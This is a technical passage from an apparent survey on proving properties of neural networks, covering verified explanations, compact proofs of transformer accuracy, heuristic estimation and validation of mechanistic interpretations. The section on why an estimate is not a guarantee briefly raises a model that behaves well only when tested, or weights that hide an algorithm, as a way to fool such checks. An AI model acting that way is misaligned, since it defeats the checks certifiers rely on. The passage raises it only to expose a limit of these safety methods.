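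For some traffic signs, the explanation covered the symbol, such as the arrow in "keep right" or the number 50. For "road work" and "no passing", which show irregular dark shapes on white, the essential pixels were in the white area. Wu and colleagues also trained a small network on TaxiNet images, reduced to 27 by 54 grey pixels, to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line. The explanations for its estimates included the centre line and a more distant line, but sometimes also an area at the bottom of the image with no line. Wu and colleagues think the network checks whether the centre line is absent there.

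### Small networks and small changes

The digit and sign networks in these comparisons had only 20 ReLU neurons each. Allowing changes of up to 3% on a similar traffic-sign network raised the average time per explanation to 3.6 hours. But making the range too small can produce an empty explanation. When ε was 1%, the network was robust to changes of that size for one image of a 0, so every pixel was irrelevant.

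VeriX can handle larger networks if it uses a verifier that bounds each neuron with straight lines and never splits cases. On a traffic-sign network with 106,416 ReLU neurons, each explanation took an average of 2.4 hours. Such a verifier often cannot decide whether a pixel is safe to free, so VeriX keeps the pixel in the explanation. On the small digit network, the average explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels.

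### Explaining a smaller network first

Running the verifier on the full network hundreds of times takes up most of the runtime. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with a smaller, abstract network. It builds this network with the interval-based merging rule from the CORA toolbox, so the network outputs an interval for each class instead of a single score.

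For every allowed input, these intervals contain the original network's scores. If the lowest possible score for "keep right" is above the highest possible score for every other sign when the pixels in A are fixed, then the original network must also score "keep right" highest. So a sufficient explanation for the abstract network is also sufficient for the original. The reverse isn't always true, because the intervals may overlap even when the original's decision never changes.

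The paper illustrates this with a toy network that has three inputs and predicts class 2. (It uses a simplified merging rule for the illustration.)

| Fixed inputs | Network | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Abstract | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
| 3 | Abstract | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No |
| 3 | Refined | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

The abstract network merges three hidden neurons into one, while the refined network merges only two of them. The refined network gives tighter intervals, which are enough to show that input 3 alone is sufficient.

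In the experiments, the program starts with 10% of the original neurons. If it cannot prove that a pixel is safe to free, it tests the counterexample on the original network, as in the merging method for ACAS Xu. If the original network's decision also changes, the pixel has to stay fixed. Otherwise the program restores another 10% of the neurons and tries again, up to the full network if necessary. It arrives at the same explanation as the ordinary greedy algorithm if both process the pixels in the same order and the verifier gives a definite answer on the full network.

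Bassan and colleagues measured average times over 100 images from each collection:

| Images | Original network only | With abstraction | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 208 s | 122 s | 41% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 36% |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 56% |

The saving is largest for traffic signs, where shrinking the network also speeds up queries the most. An average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. Explaining the decision for one sign still takes almost three hours.

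Because the explanation is sufficient at every stage, an engineer can stop early and keep what has been proved so far. After 10,000 seconds, the average explanation of a traffic sign had 231 pixels with abstraction and 502 without it.

They also varied the settings for digits. Explanations averaged 153 pixels when they tried the least sensitive pixels first, 176 when they used SHAP scores to set the order, and 231 when they went through the image in sequence. SHAP scores can't serve as premises, but they are still useful for setting the order because the verifier checks every step. The choice of ε had a stronger effect. Raising it from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 pixels to 219, so the size of an explanation means little unless ε is also stated.

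### Finding the smallest explanation

The greedy algorithm guarantees only that no pixel can be dropped from its result. A much smaller explanation may exist. For example, the algorithm may return {b, c} when {a} is also an explanation. Finding the smallest explanation requires searching over sets of pixels and, for each set, checking every allowed change to the other pixels.

This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general neural networks, which most researchers believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that, in the worst case, a program would need exponentially many calls to a verifier, and each call is itself a hard problem. VeriX and the abstraction method therefore settle for minimal explanations.

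The problem is much easier for neural additive models, which use a separate small network for each feature and add up the results. The classifier 2a + b + c − 1.5 has this form. At (1, 1, 1) its score is 2.5, and freeing a can lower the score by 2, while freeing b or c can lower it by 1. To free as many inputs as possible, we start with those that can lower the score least. Freeing b and c can lower it by 2 in total, which leaves it positive, but freeing a as well could lower it by 4 and make it negative. The smallest explanation is therefore {a}, which we found without searching over sets of inputs.

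*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that a logarithmic number of queries is enough for such models. Refaeli and colleagues describe the worst case as linear, which is far below exponential. Each query also takes little compute because it involves a small network with one input.

Additive models cannot represent interactions, such as a symptom that matters only above a certain age. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard again once a model includes interactions, even if each involves at most a fixed number of features. They avoid this either by limiting how much the interactions overlap or by using a stricter test of sufficiency that treats each part of the model separately.

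Suppose two parts of a model share an on/off feature. When it is off they contribute −2 and 3, and when it is on they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so the feature is safe to free. The stricter test sets the feature separately for each part. This allows a total of −4, so the test keeps the feature fixed. Interval analysis loses precision in the same way when it lets x and −x both equal 1. Any explanation that passes the stricter test is still sufficient, but it may not be the smallest.

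In tests on nine benchmarks, the explanations were much smaller than greedy ones and often faster to compute. The models were also more accurate than purely additive ones. This supports part of Rudin's argument for interpretable models, because choosing a suitable structure in advance made the decisions easier to explain. This approach doesn't help an engineer who has to explain an ordinary image network.

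### Hundreds of thousands of neurons

For large networks, the verifier often runs out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tests the greedy algorithm on image networks with about 25,000 and 230,000 ReLU neurons, trained so that verifiers could prove them robust. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, the algorithm took more than seven hours for each CIFAR-10 image on the larger network. It found no counterexamples, so every pixel in the explanation was included only because the verifier ran out of time.

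The proposed method sorts pixels into three groups. Invariant pixels are those the verifier has proved can vary without changing the decision. Counterfactual pixels are those for which it found a change that alters the decision. The rest are unknown. When a query runs out of time, the method labels the pixel unknown but lets it keep varying in later queries. This makes it easier for the verifier to find a change that alters the decision, so it spends less time on queries it cannot settle.

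Their program, FaVeX, also tests pixels in batches and reuses the case splits from one query in the next. It starts each search for a counterexample from the most promising input found so far. On the smaller network, they compared the two definitions using this same program, with averages over ten images:

| | MNIST, standard | MNIST, three groups | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
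| Pixels in explanation | 248 | 255 | 461 | 462 |
| Of these, counterfactual | 0 | 160 | 0 | 210 |
| Time per image | 45 min | 10 min | 2.5 h | 19 min |

The explanations are slightly larger, but they now separate pixels known to matter (counterfactual pixels) from pixels the verifier could not decide (unknown pixels). For one digit, the counterfactual pixels outlined a recognizable change into a different digit. The guarantee still requires fixing both kinds of pixels, because nobody has proved that the counterfactual pixels are sufficient alone. The results for the largest network come from only three images per collection, so they are better evidence that the method can run at that size than of how well it usually works.

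### What a certifier can use

EASA requires applicants to ensure that explanations for operators are valid. Unlike a saliency map, a sufficient explanation comes with a proof of its validity. Computing one takes minutes or hours per image, which would be too slow for a pilot but acceptable for an accident investigator. An investigator could also use it to study a mistake, since VeriX explains wrong answers in the same way as right ones. For the same reason, the proof shows only that the network will keep classifying the sign as "keep right", and someone still has to check that this classification is correct.

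The proof also covers very few images. For an average traffic sign, 357 pixels must keep their exact values, and a second photograph taken a moment later would almost certainly differ in some of them. Explaining thousands of photographs would therefore still leave almost all of the network's operating conditions uncovered. The stacking rule from explanation-based generalization also came from a proof about one example, but it applied to every box that was light enough, because it was expressed in terms of weight and volume instead of pixel values.

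The proof does not establish that the network recognizes the arrow, though an engineer may conclude this from the selected pixels, and other evidence can support it. In Bassan and colleagues' tests on traffic signs, 93% of the pixels in their explanations lay inside the area people had marked as the sign, compared with 60% for Anchors. But this measures only the pixels' location, and a network could still rely on the wrong part of the sign.

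Explanations are more useful when the features already have a meaning. Wu and colleagues suggest that a dermatologist could detect bias in a diagnosis network if skin tone appeared in an explanation. Its absence would be weaker evidence that the network is unbiased. In the three-input classifier, a has the largest weight, yet a developer who tries to free it first gets the explanation {b, c}, which omits a. If a were skin tone, this explanation would be valid but wouldn't reveal the bias. A certifier should therefore choose the order, or ask for the smallest groups of features that can change the decision. Here those groups are {a, b} and {a, c}, which both contain a.

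## Finding the largest number: turning an interpretation into a proof

Each proof about a traffic sign covered small changes to one photograph. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves how often a network is right over all its possible inputs. It shortens the proof by using a mechanistic interpretation, which is an account of the algorithm that the network's weights carry out.

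In this deliberately simple task, the network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The specification is exact, since anyone can check which number is largest. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, and on average the networks answered 99.92% of the sequences correctly.

### How attention works

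The networks are transformers, like most current language models, but with only one layer and no ReLU neurons. A transformer uses a step called attention to combine information from different positions in a sequence. In these networks it works as follows:

1. The network turns each number and its position into a vector of 32 values.
2. It compares the vector at the last position with the vector at every position, including the last, which gives four scores, s₁ to s₄.
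3. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of position i is exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)).
4. Each position supplies a list of 64 values, one for each possible answer. The network averages the four lists using the weights.
5. It adds another list, called the direct path, which depends only on the last number. The answer with the highest total is the output.

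The interpretation is that the network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by 3.44 relative to the others. For the sequence 20, 23, 22, 5, the weights are about 0.019, 0.760, 0.221 and almost 0. In each number's list, the value for that number is on average about 21.7 higher than the others. Attention's contribution to the answer 23 is therefore about (0.760 − 0.221) × 21.7 = 11.7 higher than its contribution to 22. Values on the direct path are typically about 2.5 in size, which is too small to change the result.

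The margin is much smaller for 22, 22, 23, 22. The single 23 has a weight of 0.534 and the three 22s together have 0.466, so 23 leads by only about 1.5. The direct path could reverse this lead.

Gross and colleagues worked this out for one network and then checked it on all 151. In the 64-by-64 table of scores for every pairing of a last number with another number, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next. In this pattern, the score rises with the other number and hardly depends on the last one. Setting the effect of position on the scores to zero left the average accuracy at 99.93%. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which matters only for the 2,401 sequences in which all four numbers are that small.

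### Checking a few sequences instead of 16.8 million

These measurements support the interpretation but do not prove anything about accuracy. Each proof combines a mathematical argument that a certain program never reports more than a network's true accuracy with a record of running that program on the network's actual weights. The argument holds for any weights, so a retrained network needs only a new run. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

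The simplest such program tries every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The researchers found this feasible only for sequences of up to four numbers. With ten numbers, there would be about 10¹⁸ sequences.

A shorter proof uses the structure of attention. Take the sequence (20, 9, 50, 31), and ignore the effect of position for now. Suppose we have checked that the network answers 50 for both (20, 20, 50, 31) and (9, 9, 50, 31). It must then also answer 50 for the original sequence.

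To see why, compare 50 with any wrong answer. The wrong answer's lead over 50 is a weighted average plus a term from the direct path. If we multiply this lead by the sum of exponentials in the softmax formula, which is positive, its sign stays the same and it becomes a sum with one term for each number:

f(20) + f(9) + f(50) + f(31)

Each term depends only on its own number and on the last number, which is 31 in all three sequences. The two checks show that 2f(20) + f(50) + f(31) and 2f(9) + f(50) + f(31) are both negative. Their average is the sum for the original sequence, which is therefore also negative, so the wrong answer scores lower than the correct one.

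The program therefore has to check only sequences with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few possible numbers of copies. Position has a small effect, so the program assumes the worst possible order. If a check fails, the program counts every sequence that relies on it as wrong, although the network may answer some of them correctly. This proof guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3% and takes about 34 million (2²⁵) operations. Gross and colleagues call the proof cubic because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64³.

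### Assuming the worst about the rest

Researchers often test an interpretation by removing the parts of the network it does not explain, or replacing them with typical values, and measuring how much performance changes. In a proof, they must instead assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values reduce performance the most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

Their sub-cubic proofs do more of this to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. If the third number is well below the largest, its weight is tiny, so its exact value should hardly matter. The program groups all such numbers and assumes the most harmful contribution any of them could make. It also takes the most harmful direct path over all possible last numbers, instead of pairing each last number with each largest number.

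Adding separate worst cases can give a far too pessimistic bound when they cannot occur together. Suppose the margin between two answers is the sum of −10y and 10y ± 0.1, where y is 0 or 1. The true minimum is −0.1. Minimizing the two parts separately gives −10 and −0.1, a total of −10.1, but this requires y to be 1 in the first part and 0 in the second. Interval analysis has the same kind of problem. To avoid it, the researchers move the average of the second part, 10y, into the first before minimizing. The first part becomes 0 and the second is at least −0.1, so the bound is exact.

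They call this the "mean+diff trick", and it doubles the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof at almost no cost. The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions (explained below) rounded to powers of 2:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
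| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention scores simplified | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, direct path simplified | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The simplified program keeps only the strongest pattern in a table of values and puts a limit on everything else. With a crude limit for the direct path, the proof guarantees correct answers for only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. The same networks score 99.92%, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from the proof.

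The cubic proof seems the best trade-off, since it reduces the work by a factor of four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The sub-cubic proof cuts the work by another factor of 16, but leaves almost 30% of the sequences without a guarantee. For a safety requirement, even 95.3% may be of limited use, because it is an average that counts all sequences equally, whereas the ACAS Xu properties had to hold for every input in a region. The same method could bound any other formally defined score, including one that heavily penalizes a particular kind of error.

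### Measuring what remains unexplained

Gross and colleagues also count the "unexplained dimensions" of each proof, the values that someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the proof is right about its structure. Brute force assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output values for each of 64⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ in total. The cubic proof divides the network into five tables. Three are 64 by 64 and cover attention scores, copying and the direct path, while two small ones cover the effects of position. Together they have 12,800 entries, in line with the reported figure of 2¹⁴.

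They conclude from such comparisons that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide more understanding. Across their 102 proof strategies, the shorter ones tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They could not shorten the part about copying, because they know that the network copies but not how it does so for 64 different numbers using vectors of only 32 values. The program therefore has to calculate the whole copying table. One proof provided understanding by replacing the direct path for each last number with the average over all last numbers. The guarantee hardly changed, which shows that the direct path barely depends on the last number.

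The evidence does not fully support the claim. Most of the correlation comes from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs. Among the sub-cubic proofs in the table, the one with the fewest unexplained dimensions takes more operations than the others. Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive and acknowledge that the proofs produced no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

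They also test more directly whether a better interpretation gives a better guarantee. Some of their proofs rely on the attention table having a single dominant pattern, and that pattern is more dominant in some of the 151 networks than in others. For proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee was higher where the pattern was more dominant. In the clearest case, the strength of the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee between networks. The guarantee can therefore be used to judge an interpretation, although a low guarantee may also mean that the proof was clumsy, as the mean+diff trick demonstrates.

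### When small errors add up

The most serious obstacle is an accumulation of small errors that follow no visible pattern. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each of size 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √100 × 0.1 = 1. A proof based only on their sizes must allow for all of them having the same sign, which would make the total 10.

The gap widens when errors pass through several steps. If a vector of 32 errors of size 0.1 is multiplied by a 32-by-32 matrix whose entries are randomly 0.1 or −0.1, each new error is a sum of 32 terms of size 0.01, so it is typically about 0.057 but could be as large as 0.32. After three such matrices, the typical error is about 0.018 and the worst case is about 3.3, roughly 180 times larger.

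Gross and colleagues ran into this with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices. Simplifying the finished table introduces only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately would take less work, but the worst combination of the four errors is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the resulting guarantee useless. They could avoid this only by multiplying the matrices out, which is the work they were trying to save.

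They suspect that the problem is common. A network's weights may contain a lot of what looks like noise, and there may be no short explanation of why it cancels out. In that case, better interpretation would not help. These networks are also simpler than ordinary transformers, with a single layer and no ReLU neurons or normalization steps. Adding layers, ReLU neurons or normalization would give errors more opportunities to grow.

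### Proofs for other tasks

Later proofs cover some networks with ReLU neurons. One standard test is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer's role in this task by running it on every input and listing the results. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) argues that such a list explains nothing because it is as long as the behaviour it describes. The paper instead treats the layer as calculating an integral numerically, which gives a shorter description.

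*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn to combine the elements of a finite group. For example, a network might learn to take two rearrangements of five cards and find the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not obtain a useful accuracy guarantee from either of two earlier interpretations of these networks without brute force, but their own, more detailed interpretation gave one for a large fraction of the networks they trained. The earlier interpretations had looked plausible, so this is a good example of how trying to prove a guarantee can reveal what an interpretation leaves out.

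*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism. A tighter bound means a more accurate explanation, and less computation means a simpler one. The paper also lists work by Jaburi and colleagues from the same year. Other researchers check interpretations against separate logical criteria instead of proving a bound on accuracy.

All these proofs required a person to interpret the network and write the argument by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a program could do this instead. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct the first network's internal values at many layers from one short list of active features. The proof follows the difference between the real values and the reconstruction from layer to layer:

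error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound after ten layers is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102.

Much of the new error comes from features that affect the same neuron. If one feature adds 1 to a neuron's sum and another subtracts 1, ReLU gives 0 for the two together but 1 + 0 = 1 for the two separately. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but also raised the reconstruction error by 20%. Even for the small language model in the experiments, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple stories, the method gives meaningful bounds only for individual layers. The bound for the whole model is still vacuous, and the paper presents automated proofs as possible only "in principle".

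Narrower claims can be easier to prove. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) start from an attention pattern observed for one input and prove statements about it for all inputs within a set range, such as that the same few positions still receive the most attention. As with the traffic signs, the result holds only within that range. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that proof-based interpretation methods still work only on small models.

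### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace the worst case with a typical case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, takes this approach. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu propose treating quantities as independent unless someone gives an argument that they are related. Treating the 100 errors above as independent gives a total of about 1 instead of 10.

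They call such reasoning a heuristic argument and want to make it as precise as formal proof. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares the two in detail. A proof checker decides whether a given proof of a statement is valid, while a heuristic estimator would take a description of a system and a list of arguments about it and return a numerical estimate. The estimator would not find these itself, so its estimate could be no better than the arguments it was given.

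The Alignment Research Center mainly applies this approach to disasters too rare to show up in tests. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. If the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this directly, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

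The post also sets a standard for such methods, the matching sampling principle. It conjectures that every type of network has an estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the network, is on average at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The explanation can be no longer than roughly the network itself. The estimator is not allowed to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose an argument leads to an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, but 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. The estimator would correct its figure only for those 100 inputs until it was given a reason to expect similar outputs from the rest.

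An explanation of this kind does not have to be readable. The center expects explanations to be written in a formal language, and expects that they may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An engineer would get a probability from the estimator but, unlike with the largest-number networks, would not learn what algorithm the network uses.

### Results for random networks

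*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea on feedforward networks with random weights. The two-neuron network from the opening section computes y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). If x follows a standard normal distribution, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both average 0.399, so we can calculate that y averages 3 × 0.399 = 1.197 without running the network. In a deeper network, the sums in later layers don't exactly follow a normal distribution, so the method tracks their averages, how they vary together and, for more precision, further statistics that describe the departure from normality.

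For networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, its estimates were typically within 30% of the true probability for events as rare as one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost certainly miss.

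The guarantees depend on these networks being untrained, with random weights. When the researchers used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the small network learned slightly less efficiently than it did with ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. They list trained networks as an open problem, and the center has since launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for networks with random weights.

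### Why an estimate is not a guarantee

If training happens to give all 100 errors the same sign, the true total is 10 and the heuristic estimate is wrong by a factor of ten. The TaxiNet analysis relied on a similar assumption about errors in successive camera frames. An attacker, or a model that behaves well only when tested, could produce errors that line up this way on purpose.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), written by one of its researchers, accepts that an estimator built on unproved assumptions "could have terrible performance". It argues that when an assumption fails, there must be a structural reason that someone can add to the explanation. But the center cannot yet extract such reasons from trained networks, and the post admits that the center does not fully understand a single non-trivial example.

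The finished weights may not be enough to find these reasons. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in the same way, then in the worst case no fast analysis of the weights would find it. The center therefore plans to monitor training and record each piece of structure as it forms. A certifier would then need a trustworthy record of the training as well as the network, which goes further than EASA's request for evidence that training is reproducible and stable.

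A heuristic estimate could still be useful to a certifier. Some requirements are limits on failure rates, and a rough estimate for a one-in-a-million event may be more informative than thousands of tests in which it never happens. But to rely on the estimate, the certifier needs to know how wrong it could be. The Alignment Research Center does not require its estimator to verify the explanation it receives, and aims for accuracy on average over the randomness of training. A certifier has to approve one particular network, which could be an exception even if the estimator is accurate on average.

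## Logical formulas and image classifiers: checking a proposed mechanism

Gross and colleagues judged an interpretation by the accuracy it could guarantee, which concerns only the network's outputs. But two algorithms can give the same outputs and work differently inside. To find out whether a logical formula can be true, for example, one program might try every combination of true and false values, while another follows chains of implications until it reaches a contradiction. Both always give the right answer, so to tell which algorithm a network has learned, we have to compare its intermediate steps with theirs.

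### Four axioms

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, adapt abstract interpretation to check a proposed mechanism. They divide both the network T and the interpretation H, a human-readable program, into n stages. A map αᵢ translates the network's internal values after stage i into the program's symbols, and a map γᵢ translates symbols back into internal values. In the earlier recurrent network that tracked whether a string had an even number of a's, α would map a positive h to "even" and a negative h to "odd", and γ could map "even" to 0.96 and "odd" to −0.96.

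Let T[i] be stage i alone and T[1..i] the first i stages in sequence. At every stage, each axiom requires an equation to hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs x drawn from a chosen distribution:

1. Prefix equivalence: after i stages, the network and the program have reached matching states.
   αᵢ(T[1..i](x)) = H[1..i](α₀(x))
2. Component equivalence: starting from the network's own state, stage i of the program gives the same result as stage i of the network.
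   αᵢ(T[1..i](x)) = H[i](αᵢ₋₁(T[1..i−1](x)))
3. Prefix replaceability: if the program runs the first i stages and the network runs the rest, the final output stays the same.
   T(x) = T[i+1..n](γᵢ(H[1..i](α₀(x))))
4. Component replaceability: if the program runs only stage i and the network runs all the others, the final output stays the same.
   T(x) = T[i+1..n](γᵢ(H[i](αᵢ₋₁(T[1..i−1](x)))))

Checking components one at a time is not enough, because small errors can add up. Suppose each of ten stages in the program is wrong on a different 10% of inputs. Every stage passes the component test with ε = 0.1, but the program as a whole may be wrong on every input.

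A sound abstraction has to cover every input, whereas these axioms only require agreement on most inputs. An engineer can therefore check them easily by running the network on a test set, counting the violations and calculating a confidence limit for ε. However, an interpretation that passes can still fail on a rare input. Palumbo and colleagues consider the four axioms necessary for a valid interpretation, though perhaps not sufficient.

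### A transformer that solves 2-SAT

A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining two terms with "or". A term is a variable or its negation. The 2-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause. The formula "(a or b) and (b or not c)" is satisfiable, for instance with a true and both b and c false. The formula "(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b)" is unsatisfiable, because each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false. Unlike 3-SAT, which Katz and colleagues used to show that verification is hard, 2-SAT has fast algorithms.

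Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer on 1.2 million random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. It classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly. The network has two blocks, each with an attention step followed by a layer of ReLU neurons.

In the first block, the position of the second term in each clause attends mainly to itself and the first term. The researchers concluded that this block parses the formula into clauses and stores each clause at the position of its second term. The second block then attends mostly to those positions.

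Only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons in the second block noticeably affect the output, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". Each one's activation depends on which assignments satisfy the formula. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so a small network can check them all. According to the interpretation, the 34 neurons evaluate the formula under various assignments, and the output layer classifies it as satisfiable if any of these neurons is on.

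To describe each neuron, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict whether its value exceeds 0.5. Each decision in the tree depends on whether the formula is true under a particular assignment of its variables, such as true, true, false, false and true. They also tried a simpler description, a list of assignments for each neuron, which predicts that the neuron is on if at least one of them satisfies the formula. Trees can express more than lists, which matters for some neurons because certain satisfying assignments lower their value.

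The table gives upper limits, at 95% confidence, for the share of formulas that violate each axiom:

| Stage of the program | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse into clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evaluate, with trees | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Evaluate, with lists | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
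| Answer, after trees | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Answer, after lists | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The lists reproduce the network's answers better than the trees do, but they predict its internal state much worse. Someone who compared only outputs would therefore choose the less accurate account of the mechanism. Even the trees fail on up to 18% of formulas, partly because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. If the errors were independent, an error rate of 0.6% per neuron would produce that figure.

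The results also depend on the researchers' choice to have γ translate "on" back into a neuron value of 2, well above the threshold of 0.5. Without this boost, replacing the first two stages changes up to 24.9% of the answers with trees and 13.5% with lists. The strength of a neuron's response evidently affects the network's answers, and an on/off description leaves it out.

The result also depends on how a match is defined. Palumbo and colleagues also tested an earlier interpretation of a network that uses sines and cosines to add numbers modulo 113. They found no mismatches when they treated internal states with the same effect on later stages as equal. When they instead rounded the values of the middle stage to one decimal place, ε rose to 1, the worst possible score.

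### Finding circuits with a verifier

In larger networks, researchers usually look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components that they believe produces a particular behaviour. They test it by patching, which means fixing all the other components at replacement values, such as zero or an average. If the output hardly changes on a sample of inputs, they accept the circuit.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. Let f(x) be the network's output and f_C(x; a) the circuit's output when the removed components have the values a. For an allowed difference δ and a continuous region Z of inputs, they define two guarantees:

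- Input robustness: for fixed replacement values a, |f_C(z; a) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z.
- Patching robustness: for each chosen input x, |f_C(x; a) − f(x)| ≤ δ for all values a that the removed components can take on inputs in Z.

The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x) illustrates these requirements. If the circuit is the first neuron, with the second fixed at 0, it agrees with the network for x between 0 and 1. If the region extends down to −0.1, the circuit gives 0 there while the network gives 0.2, so input robustness fails for δ = 0.1. A test at x = 0.5 would miss this. Patching robustness fails even at x = 0.5, because the removed neuron can take any value from 0 to 0.1 on this region, which adds up to 0.2 to the output.

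To prove input robustness, the program joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then checks whether the outputs of the original network and the circuit can differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the network and the circuit receive separate inputs, and the network supplies the values of the circuit's removed components.

To find a circuit, the program uses the greedy algorithm from the traffic-sign explanations, removing components instead of freeing pixels. Hadad and colleagues compared a version that tests agreement on samples with one that proves input robustness. They used image networks of the kind found in the verification competition and ran each version on 100 batches of inputs. A component is a neuron for the digits and a convolutional filter, which looks for one pattern across the image, for the rest. The table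 gives average sizes and times:

| Images | Size, by sampling | Circuits robust, by sampling | Size, by proof | Time, by proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

Sampling took less than a second per circuit. The circuits found by proof all score perfectly because they are robust by construction. Most circuits found by sampling fail within a small region around the inputs used to find them, although circuits with at most about three more components on average would have passed.

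Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages passed the check for patching robustness. The proved circuits were about the same size, and for the digits they were smaller, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for averages. Finding a proved circuit took from three minutes for TaxiNet to 90 minutes for CIFAR-10.

### How small is minimal?

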